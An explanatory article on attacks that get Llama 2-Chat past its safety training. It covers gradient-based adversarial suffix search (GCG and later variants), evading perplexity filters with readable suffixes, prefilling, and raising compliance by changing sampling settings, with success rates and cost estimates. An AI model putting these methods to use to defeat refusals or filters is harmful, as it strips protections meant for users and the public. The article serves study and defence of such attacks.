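# White-box jailbreak and decoding attacks on Llama 2-Chat

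## Llama 2-Chat and what open weights expose

Llama 2-Chat is a family of conversational language models that Meta released in July 2023. Meta trained the models to decline harmful requests and published their weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware could run, inspect and alter the models. The combination of safety training and open weights made Llama 2-Chat a standard subject for research on jailbreaks, which are inputs or changes of settings that make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Llama 2-Chat resisted most attacks of its time better than other open models did, but attacks that researchers tailored to it succeeded, in some tests on nearly every request.

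Two kinds of attack stand out in that work. One uses the model's internals to search for an adversarial suffix, a string of text that makes the model comply when added to the end of a request. The other leaves the request alone and changes how the software picks the words of the answer.

### How Meta trained it to refuse

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built the models. Meta first trained a base model, Llama 2, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across 2 trillion tokens of public text. It chose not to strip toxic text from that material, partly because it had found that lightly filtered models needed fewer safety examples later. Llama 2-Chat's refusals therefore came mostly from the training that followed.

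Meta began with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on written examples. Annotators wrote prompts that might provoke an unsafe answer, along with the answer the model should give. Meta collected 27,540 examples across helpfulness and safety. It stopped collecting safety examples after a few thousand, because by then the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

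Reinforcement learning from human feedback took over from there. An annotator wrote a prompt, compared two answers and picked the better one or, when collecting safety data, the safer one. From more than a million such choices, together with existing public datasets, Meta trained two reward models, networks that give an answer a single score. One scored helpfulness and the other safety, since a single scorer can struggle when the two aims conflict. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training reduces the loss

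$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $m$ is a margin that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. The loss is small when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by clearly more than the margin.

Meta then trained the chat model using these scores. In the earlier rounds, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. Meta trained the smaller models on the large model's selected answers, so their safety behaviour is partly copied from it. Later Meta added proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that adjusts the weights in small steps towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Meta based the reward on the safety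 score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or that score was below 0.15, and on the helpfulness score otherwise.

Meta also used a technique called safety context distillation. It put a short instruction to behave responsibly in front of risky prompts and collected the model's more careful answers. It then trained the model on those answers with the instruction removed, so that the model would answer carefully without it. Some of the distilled answers were vague, so Meta kept a distilled answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

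Meta also hired or assigned more than 350 people to look for failures in the models by hand, a practice called red-teaming. The testers, who included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried approaches such as hypothetical questions, misspellings and long dialogues. Meta used their findings in further training. Over several rounds, the number of prompts that drew a violating answer from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

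That is a real improvement, but it was measured against prompts written by people. A person could write every style of attack that Touvron and colleagues name, from role play to false premises, and none resembles a string found by automated search. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that manual red teaming cannot cover the full range of situations a model might meet, and they built a benchmark for comparing automated attacks.

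In Meta's own tests, three raters judged each answer to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, and Llama 2-Chat's share of violations was comparable to or lower than that of the open and closed models tested alongside it. Touvron and colleagues caution that their content standards probably favoured their own model. They also concede that safety training sometimes made the model refuse harmless requests. These false refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 per cent, but much more common on a set of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous.

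Vicuna, Falcon and MPT all had public chat versions before July 2023, and Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with them. But Touvron and colleagues did not regard the public models of the time as substitutes for ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose makers had tuned them heavily to human preferences through a process "often not transparent or easily reproducible". Outside researchers could send those products prompts and read the replies. With Llama 2-Chat, they could also read a long account of the safety training, load the model, compare it with the untuned base model, and calculate how each token of a request changed the chance of a refusal.

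### From a request to an answer

A chat model is a text predictor, so software must turn the conversation into a single string. The chat template is the fixed layout for that string, with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the answer should start. The system prompt is an instruction that the operator places before the conversation, for example to answer briefly or in French. Safety context distillation was an attempt to build the effect of one kind of system prompt into the weights. Mazeika and colleagues still list the system prompt among the factors that may affect how well a model withstands jailbreaks, so tests with and without one should be treated as different tests.

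The software then splits the string into tokens, which for Llama 2 come from a vocabulary of about 32,000. For the next position in the text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose someone asks an overcautious toy model for a joke about a colleague, and only four tokens can be the first word of the answer. "Sorry" has a logit of 4, "Why" has 3, "One" has 2 and "My" has 0. The formula gives them probabilities of about 66, 24, 9 and 1 per cent.

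Decoding is the procedure that picks each next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the toy model would apologise every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one answer in three would open with something other than an apology. The temperature, top-k and top-p settings change the probabilities before the draw. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the string, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer or reaches a length limit. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the first word of an answer affects everything that follows.

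A company that hosts a model runs these steps itself and decides which ones customers can change, but anyone who has downloaded the weights controls all of them.

### What each attack needs

White-box access to a model includes its parameters and gradients, whereas black-box access is limited to its inputs and outputs. A gradient here is a list of numbers that measure how much a quantity, such as the probability of a compliant answer, would rise or fall with a small change to each part of the input. Computing it requires the weights, because the computation works backwards through the model. The attacks on Llama 2-Chat differ in how much white-box access they use.

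| Attack | What the attacker must have | Are open weights necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for a suffix | Gradients with respect to the input | Yes, for the search; the finished suffix is plain text |
| Suffix search guided by scores | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | No, if the service returns them |
| Changed decoding | Control of the sampling settings | No, if the service accepts them |
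| Prefilling | Control of the first tokens of the answer | No, if the service lets a customer begin the answer |

Of the kinds of access these attacks use, only gradients strictly require open weights, although all of the attacks are commonly described as attacks on open-weight models. Commercial interfaces have exposed each of the other three because developers have ordinary uses for them. For example, a low temperature makes output more repeatable, and a prefilled opening can force an answer into a particular format.

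The newest closed models expose less than their predecessors did. In October 2025, Anthropic still let developers set either temperature or top-p on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. It ended support for all three sampling settings with Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. By late 2026, requests to Claude Sonnet 5.5 that included any of these settings returned an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. Anthropic also told developers moving to Claude Haiku 5.5 to delete all three.

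Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5 reject prefills, in which the developer writes the start of the model's answer, whereas Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models accept them. Anthropic lists the purposes for which developers had been using prefills, including getting past unwanted refusals, and suggests a replacement for each.

OpenAI's rules depend on reasoning, the working that newer models produce before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, which implies that they still accept sampling settings and return token probabilities when reasoning is off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer it. Developers had run into a similar restriction on earlier models. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs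 support removed?*, a user quoted an error message saying that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, but reported getting some from GPT-5.1.

The restrictions may not be a response to jailbreak research, since neither company's guide gives a reason for them. They apply only to those companies' customers. Someone who runs Llama 2-Chat on their own machine has every form of access in the table, and can also retrain the model or edit its internal activations.

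### What an attack success rate measures

Nearly all the findings about these attacks take the form of an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which a judge counts the model's reply as compliance. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate for a single harmful behaviour $y$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

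Here the attack $g$ produces $N$ test inputs, $x_1$ to $x_N$. The target model $f$ replies to each input $x_i$ with $f_T(x_i)$, which is cut off after $T$ tokens, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For efficiency, the definition assumes greedy decoding, so each input has exactly one reply. The test therefore cannot detect an attack that works purely by changing the sampling settings.

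An attack's success rate depends heavily on which requests are tested. Mazeika and colleagues found that most earlier evaluations covered fewer than 100 distinct behaviours, and that the literature used at least nine different set-ups with little overlap. Their benchmark has 510 behaviours. An attack that works on a short list of similar requests may do much worse on a broad one, and two papers that report the same percentage may have tested quite different behaviours.

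The attacker's budget matters at least as much. Suppose an attacker tries each of ten requests twenty times, and one attempt per request succeeds. The success rate is 5 per cent if every attempt is counted, but 100 per cent if a request counts as broken once any attempt on it works. Meta's human evaluation used a fixed list of prompts, so it is weak evidence of how the model would fare against an attacker who keeps adjusting the input until something works.

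The judge used to score replies can also distort the results. Many early papers searched the reply for set strings, such as stock refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that with these judges, reply length alone could shift the success rate by up to 30 per cent, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens in their own tests. They also tested various judges on difficult cases, including random harmless paragraphs and replies that open with a refusal but then comply, and many commonly used judges did badly. Meta's red-teamers had seen some intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat call a topic inappropriate and then provide the material anyway. A judge that only checks for a refusal would have marked those answers as safe.

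## The GCG suffix attack on Llama 2-Chat

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is an automated search for an adversarial suffix. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's answers. GCG adds 20 tokens after a request and leaves the request, system prompt and chat template unchanged. The finished suffix mostly reads as gibberish. One such suffix made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 84 of 100 requests that were not used in the search. Earlier researchers had reported that they could not get reliable attacks on safety-trained models from automatic searches.

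### What the search minimises

A search needs a number to reduce. GCG's number, called the loss, measures how unlikely the model is to begin its answer with an affirmative opening that the attacker has chosen. If $x$ is the whole input, suffix included, and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ are the tokens of that opening, the loss is the negative logarithm of the opening's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y_{1:H}\mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(y_i\mid x,\,y_{1:i-1})$$

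An opening the model is certain to produce has a loss of 0. An opening with a probability of 0.10 has a loss of 2.30, and each doubling of the probability lowers the loss by about 0.69. The search may change only the suffix tokens.

The opening is a brief agreement followed by a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues saw two drawbacks to targeting a complete harmful answer instead. Many different answers would satisfy any request, so the attacker's chosen wording might be improbable even for a model that was about to comply. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work on many. They expected the model to answer the request once it had begun by agreeing, a pattern that people who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already noticed.

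They also decided against the other extreme, a target of one agreeable word. Researchers attacking models that accept images had often found one word to be enough. With text alone, though, the search might find a suffix that cancels the request, for instance by asking for a joke instead, so that the model says the agreeable word and then tells a joke. Restating the request in the target rules this out.

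In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on each token of the target opening during GCG runs and traced most of the difficulty to the first token. GCG's loss weights every token equally, so progress on the easier later tokens can outweigh the signal from the first. They split the search into two stages, first finding a suffix that produces an agreeable first word, then continuing from that suffix towards the full opening. With the same total number of steps, this raised success on held-out requests from ordinary GCG's 19.5 per cent to 39.0 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat under HarmBench's conditions.

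### One step of the search

Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can form roughly $10^{90}$ suffixes. Even a search that changed one token at a time would have 640,000 swaps to try at every step (20 positions times 32,000 tokens), each needing its own run of the model. GCG uses the gradient to avoid most of those runs.

Inside the model, a token starts out as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each item in the vocabulary. The entry for the token itself is 1 and all the others are 0. The calculations that follow would work just as well on fractions, so the gradient of the loss with respect to this list exists, even though no real token is a fraction. Write $g_{i,b}$ for the gradient's entry for token $b$ at position $i$. The estimated change in the loss from replacing the current token $a$ with $b$ is then

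$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for all 640,000 swaps. But the estimate can be badly wrong, because gradients are reliable only for small changes and replacing a token is a large one.

GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. For each of the 20 positions, it takes the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which makes 5,120 candidate swaps. It draws 512 at random, runs the model on each altered prompt and computes the exact loss. It then applies the swap with the lowest loss to the suffix and computes a new gradient for the next step. The algorithm, as Zou and colleagues write it, adopts the best swap in the batch even when that swap is worse than making no change, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

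A toy example shows why the exact check matters. Suppose a small cookery model answers every request for a soup recipe with a question about allergies. An experimenter wants a suffix that makes it start its answer with "Leek". The suffix has two positions, each filled from a vocabulary of five tokens: lamp, moss, quick, river and seven. The starting suffix, "lamp lamp", gives "Leek" a probability of 0.10, so the loss is 2.30. The experimenter shortlists two tokens for each position and draws three of the four resulting candidates.

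| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Exact loss | Probability of "Leek" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| Position 1 to "river" | −0.9 | 2.40 | 0.09 |
| Position 1 to "moss" | −0.4 | 2.15 | 0.12 |
| Position 2 to "seven" | −0.5 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Position 2 to "quick" | −0.7 | not drawn | – |

"River" has the lowest estimated loss based on the gradient, about 1.40, but it raises the actual loss to 2.40. "Seven" has a higher estimated loss but doubles the probability of the target, so the suffix becomes "lamp seven". "Quick" might have done better. GCG allows such misses because a larger batch would take more computation, and a later step may draw the same token again.

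At the settings Zou and colleagues used, GCG runs the model 512 times per step for 500 steps, or 256,000 times for one suffix, and also computes 500 gradients. A search that tried every possible swap would need two and a half times as much computation for a single step as GCG needs for its entire run. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) counted 513,000 evaluations for a search over two models, twice the total for one model. They estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, which can succeed with one to five gradient computations.

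### What GCG changed in older methods

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea of using a one-hot gradient to find promising swaps in *HotFlip*. They attacked classifiers, which sort texts into categories, mostly by changing single characters. In one example, changing one letter in a news item about Soweto moved it from "World" to "Sci/Tech". HotFlip estimates the best change from the gradient without running the model on each alternative. To combine several changes, it uses beam search, which keeps a handful of partly built solutions and extends each one. A greedy version of HotFlip would have chosen "river" in the toy case and made the result worse.

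Shin, Razeghi and colleagues added the exact check in *AutoPrompt* (2020). They were searching for extra words that would draw out what language models already knew, not for jailbreaks. With such words in the prompt, the model RoBERTa classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 91 per cent accuracy, without retraining for the task. AutoPrompt takes one position in the added text, shortlists the most promising tokens for it, runs the model on each and keeps the best. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes a later implementation that picks the position at random. If AutoPrompt had picked the first position in the toy case, it would have tested "river" and "moss" and finished with a loss of 2.15.

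GCG draws candidate replacements from every position in the suffix, while AutoPrompt draws each batch from a single position. Zou and colleagues call this difference "seemingly minor", but it might matter because some positions may have no helpful replacement at a given step, and AutoPrompt can use a whole batch on one of them. GCG spreads the same batch across the suffix, with about 26 candidates per position, and keeps the swap that helps most.

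The comparison with AutoPrompt may overstate GCG's advantage somewhat. Zou and colleagues gave both methods a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and a batch of 512 candidates. AutoPrompt changes only one position at each step, so it had only 256 different swaps to try. If they filled its batch from that list, at least half of the candidates were repeats, and this waste would account for some of GCG's lead. It seems unlikely to explain the whole gap on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was large.

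### AdvBench and the white-box results

To test the attack, Zou and colleagues made a benchmark called AdvBench. One half consists of 500 harmful strings, between 3 and 44 tokens long, and the attacker succeeds only if the model reproduces the string exactly. The other half consists of 500 harmful behaviours, written as instructions. Here the attacker succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes took a person to decide. (Later users of the behaviours count 520 of them.)

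Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours by hand. They then gave five examples at a time to a version of Vicuna without safety training, which generated ten more each time. A benchmark made this way is likely to contain many requests in the same style, which probably makes it easier for one suffix to work on many of them.

Zou et al. ran three experiments on each model. In the first, they searched for a separate prompt for each of 100 strings, with the 20 tokens as the entire user message. In the second, they searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 behaviours. In the third, they searched for one universal suffix using 25 behaviours and tested it on those 25 and 100 others. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

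| Test | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | Vicuna-7B, GCG | Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | 57 | 3 | 88 | 25 |
| Single behaviours | 56 | 45 | 99 | 95 |
| Universal suffix, 25 training behaviours | 88 | 36 | 100 | 96 |
| Universal suffix, 100 held-out behaviours | 84 | 35 | 98 | 98 |

Llama-2-7B-Chat was harder to attack than Vicuna-7B in every test. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG on harmful behaviours, and the two methods differed clearly only on exact strings, while on Llama's held-out behaviours GCG succeeded more than twice as often as AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues also tried PEZ and GBDA, two methods that search over continuous values instead of discrete tokens. Neither produced any exact strings, and neither had a success rate above 1 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat in any test.

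For exact strings on Llama, Zou and colleagues give 57 per cent in their table and overview but 55 per cent once in the text. The difference is two strings out of 100, which is too small to matter. They also write that GCG succeeded on "a vast majority of instances" of single behaviours, which is generous for a rate of 56 per cent. Sampling error alone could move a rate like that by about ten points in either direction.

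The exact strings test how closely an attacker can control the model's output, but the attacker already has the sentence it is trying to elicit. The behaviours are closer to what people usually mean by a jailbreak.

### Why one universal suffix did better

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a single suffix worked on 84 per cent of new requests, while suffixes fitted to individual requests worked on 56 per cent. This is odd, because a suffix fitted to one request only has to work on that request, so it ought to do at least as well.

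If one suffix works on 84 per cent of requests, then a working 20-token suffix exists for each of those requests. Assuming the two sets of 100 requests were about equally difficult, many of the individual searches must have missed a working suffix, which partly explains why they succeeded on only 56 per cent. That figure therefore reflects the limits of the search more than the model's resistance.

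Zou and colleagues ran no experiment to separate the possible causes, so we can only guess why the universal search was better at finding them. Unlike the ordinary procedure, the universal one adds up the losses and gradients from several requests, after limiting the size of each gradient so that no single request dominates. It also starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than using all 25 from the start.

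One plausible explanation is that each new request gets a head start. The search does not begin again from an arbitrary string, because it already has a suffix that defeats refusals elsewhere. The results of Liu and colleagues fit this idea, since their gains also came from starting with a suffix that had solved the first word. The universal search can also use far more computing. Once all 25 requests are in play, the model must run each candidate 25 times, so a full search could take up to 6.4 million runs, against 256,000 for a single request. (It is still cheaper than 100 separate searches, which need 25.6 million.)

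Another possibility is that training on several requests averages out the quirks of each. A suffix that exploits an accident of one request's wording does little to reduce the combined loss over 25 requests. Zou and colleagues report anecdotally that suffixes trained on several requests and several models were more likely to contain recognisable structure, including fragments of English that seemed to ask for the affirmative opening. In *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, Wang and Qi (2025) gave extra weight to the target tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Most of these concerned the format of an answer, such as a marker for a first step. Some suffixes trained this way on a single request then worked on most other requests. So a suffix trained on one request can work on others if the objective steers it towards something that all compliant answers share.

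A third explanation concerns the loss. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the GCG suffix with the lowest loss is not guaranteed to produce a jailbreak. An ordinary search only lowers the loss, while the universal procedure also checks that the suffix succeeds before adding another request. This check may keep the search closer to the attacker's aim, which is to make the model comply.

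None of these explanations can be complete, because the advantage does not appear everywhere. AutoPrompt used the same universal procedure on the same model, and its success rate fell from 45 per cent on single behaviours to 35 per cent on held-out ones. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, used a different search and also found the reverse. Their single-request suffixes succeeded in 20.5 per cent of cases on Llama 2-Chat and their universal suffixes in 12.5 per cent, even though they tested the universal ones on the same requests they had trained them on. Universal suffixes did worse on all of their five models except Vicuna. The number of training requests matters too, since *AutoDAN* (2023) reports that suffixes GCG had fitted to little training data lost much of their success on new requests.

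The 84 per cent figure also comes from a single suffix. A hundred test requests are enough to show that this suffix was widely effective, but a second search with a different random draw might have found a better suffix or a much worse one.

### Can a filter catch gibberish?

An obvious objection to GCG is that nobody writes like that. A service could refuse any prompt containing a run of nonsense, and the attack would fail before the model saw it. The usual tool for this is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

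$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 12 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

Jain and colleagues tested such a filter in 2023 on five open models, though not on Llama 2-Chat. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so all of these requests would pass. They also tried a version that scores the prompt in windows of ten tokens, to detect short stretches of nonsense within long fluent passages. The windowed filter caught every GCG suffix on all five models, while the plain one missed 1 per cent on one model and none on the others.

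When Jain and colleagues ran the filters on harmless instructions, the plain version flagged about 6 per cent and the windowed version about 9 per cent, with the worst model flagging 16 per cent. They considered dropping one harmless request in ten untenable, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to further checks instead. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) reports that Alon and Kamfonas reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about the false alarms from using perplexity alone.

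An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and fluent. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding the suffix's perplexity to GCG's loss. As they put more weight on fluency, the success rate fell below that of harmful requests with no suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped somewhat, raising the share of attacks that succeeded from 32 to 52 per cent and the share that got past the windowed filter from 17 to 32 per cent. Jain and colleagues attributed the poor results to the weakness of existing search methods for text and left open whether better ones would be developed.

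Within months, *AutoDAN* presented a gradient-based search for readable suffixes. Its suffixes had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary users' prompts, so a perplexity filter that admitted even half of normal traffic would let them through. The objection therefore holds against the original GCG but not against suffix attacks in general. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly reports that, in tests on Gemini models, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack made of unreadable tokens and poorly against a readable one. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity and could set off false alarms.

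A more basic problem with the defence is that whoever runs Llama 2-Chat has to install it. Anyone running a private copy can leave the filter out, and Jain and colleagues note that someone who can retrain the model not to refuse doesn't need a suffix. Filters matter mainly for hosted services, including the closed models on which Zou and colleagues tried suffixes found on open models.

### Suffix searches since 2025

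Newer searches have raised the success rate on Llama 2-Chat considerably. Wang and Qi tested 200 AdvBench behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a separate suffix for each, and reported a success rate of 99.5 per cent for their method against 66.0 per cent for GCG. Their method weights the harder tokens of the target and penalises the word "I", because most refusals contain it. The average search fell from 534 steps to 41, counting each failed search at its maximum length.

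*SlotGCG* (2026) exploits the fact that the added tokens work better in some positions than in others. It reports success rates of 80 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 52 per cent for GCG, and 78 per cent on the 13-billion-parameter version, compared with 58 per cent for GCG. Combining the same idea with a later variant of GCG raised the rate on the larger model to 94 per cent.

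Biswas and colleagues report much lower success rates. Their search treats each position in the suffix as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, adjusts all positions together and picks the most likely token for each. On 200 requests from four benchmarks, it succeeded against Llama 2-Chat 20.5 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent for GCG. On the 50 requests from AdvBench, GCG succeeded 12 per cent of the time.

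GCG's success rate on single AdvBench requests ranges from 12 per cent in one study to 66 per cent in another, on what is nominally the same model. Differences in how the studies judged replies probably explain much of the gap. Biswas and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if two models agreed, and they set a high threshold for one of them. Wang and Qi searched for stock phrases, then used a classifier for toxic language, and had people judge the uncertain cases. They also allowed up to 1,000 steps, twice as many as Zou and colleagues.

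Tokenization can also affect GCG's results. GCG searches over tokens, but an attacker sends text, which the software splits into tokens again. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that the token for an exclamation mark changes when Llama's software converts it to text and back, which alters the suffix's length and makes the result unstable. Biswas and colleagues started their GCG runs from a row of exclamation marks separated by spaces.

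Some of the reported progress may also come from better tuning rather than new ideas. *Claudini* (2026) compares many suffix-search methods by the loss they reach. On Llama-2-7B, GCG averaged 4.15 and the best of the later variants listed averaged 3.41. The original GCG reached 3.05 after 100 trials to tune its settings. The spread between runs was about 1 in each case, so the ranking is uncertain, and a lower loss does not guarantee more jailbreaks. Even so, a new method that beats GCG at its 2023 settings may do so because those settings are poorly tuned.

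## What sampling settings do to refusals

An attacker who controls the decoding can try to get past a refusal by changing the sampling settings, without adding a suffix or otherwise changing the request. The most important settings are temperature, top-k and top-p.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

The temperature $T$ divides every logit before the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

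At a temperature $T$ of 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Higher temperatures bring them closer together, and lower ones push them further apart. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so sampling becomes equivalent to greedy decoding.

Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens altogether. If $S$ is the set of tokens that remain, the software rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one again:

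$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad p'_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

With top-k, $S$ holds the $k$ most likely tokens. With top-p, $S$ is the smallest set of most likely tokens for which $\sum_{j \in S} p_j \ge P$, where $P$ is a chosen threshold. Unlike top-k, top-p keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few of them.

Suppose a model has only two possible first tokens for its answer to a request. One starts a refusal and has a probability of 0.99, while the other starts to comply and has a probability of 0.01.

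| Setting | Chance of the complying token in one draw | Chance of at least one in 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Temperature 1 | 1% | 39% |
| Temperature 2 | 9% | 99% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, then top-p 0.95 | 9% | 99% |
| Temperature 1, top-k 2 | 1% | 39% |

Suppose a refusing token has a probability of 0.99 and a complying token has 0.01. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between their logits, so the odds of a refusal drop from 99:1 to about 10:1. At a temperature of 1, top-p of 0.95 removes the complying token because the refusing token passes the threshold on its own. If the software applies a temperature of 2 first, the refusing token's probability falls to about 0.91, so top-p keeps both tokens. Top-k of 2 keeps both whatever their probabilities.

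A real vocabulary has thousands of other tokens, and a high temperature raises their probabilities too. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant tokens have a combined probability of 0.001, which leaves 0.989 for the refusing token. At a temperature of 2, the irrelevant tokens take about 74 per cent of the draws, and the complying token rises only to about 2 per cent. A top-p of 0.95 would keep most of the irrelevant tokens, but a top-k of 20 would remove nearly all of them and bring the complying token back up to 9 per cent. So a high temperature is most likely to produce compliance when another setting keeps the text coherent.

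Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model, in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. At a temperature of 2 and the model's default top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 99.97 per cent of answers as degenerate (incoherent or repetitive). They had to switch to a cutoff that adapts to how spread out the probabilities are before they could test the model's refusals.

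### Average compliance and the best of many attempts

The last two columns of the table answer different questions. The average compliance rate, which counts every attempt, shows what ordinary users will see. An attacker who can keep asking cares only whether any attempt works. If each draw complies with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ draws is

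$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1 per cent and $n$ at 50, this gives the 39 per cent in the table. (The example covers only the first token. A model that starts to comply may still refuse a sentence later, so the chance of a harmful answer is lower.)

A model's average compliance rate across many requests is not enough to work out how many of those requests it will comply with at least once over repeated attempts. For example, two models could each comply with 1 per cent of all attempts across 100 requests. The first has a 1 per cent chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the request. The second always complies with one request and never with the other 99. After 50 attempts at each request, the first model would have complied at least once with about 39 requests and the second with one.

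### Comparing settings in practice

In *S-EVAL*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the sampling settings of two model families, Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen. They started from 1,000 risky requests in English and changed one setting at a time, leaving the other two at their defaults. They tested temperature and top-p at 0, 0.5 and 1, and top-k at 0, 50 and 100. Safety fell steadily as temperature or top-p rose. As top-k rose, safety fell at first and then levelled off. They suggest that the extra tokens admitted by a large top-k are too unlikely to matter much, and that top-p removes some of them.

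The test was biased towards showing a loss of safety, however, because Yuan and colleagues used only requests that a model had answered safely under greedy decoding. Each model therefore started with a perfect score, which could only stay the same or fall. For example, a model might refuse 80 of 100 requests under greedy decoding. If sampling turned four of those refusals into compliance and four of the 20 cases of compliance into refusals, the model would still refuse 80 requests, but a test restricted to the original 80 would show safety falling from 100 to 95 per cent.

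Judge errors would push the score in the same direction. The judge model had a balanced accuracy of 88 per cent in English on a separate human-labelled test, so it would probably have marked some safe answers as unsafe once sampling changed their wording. The results show that sampling can make Llama 2-Chat comply with some requests it otherwise refuses, but they don't show that the model complies more often overall.

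In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) measured compliance over all 440 unsafe instructions, which are spread evenly over 44 topics. They normally sampled one answer to each instruction at a temperature of 0.7. They also reran six open models, not including Llama 2-Chat, with greedy decoding, because a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues had given evidence that decoding settings can noticeably affect safety. The compliance rates differed by one to five percentage points. Four models complied slightly more often under greedy decoding, and two slightly less.

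A temperature of 0.7 is also a mild test because any temperature below 1 sharpens the model's probabilities. In the two-token example, it would cut the complying token's chance from 1 per cent to 0.14 per cent. One sample per request at that setting would seldom turn a confident refusal into compliance, so results similar to those of greedy decoding are expected. They provide little evidence about higher temperatures or repeated attempts.

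In a later paper, *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) put 876 harmful requests to four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five different random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests received more than one label.

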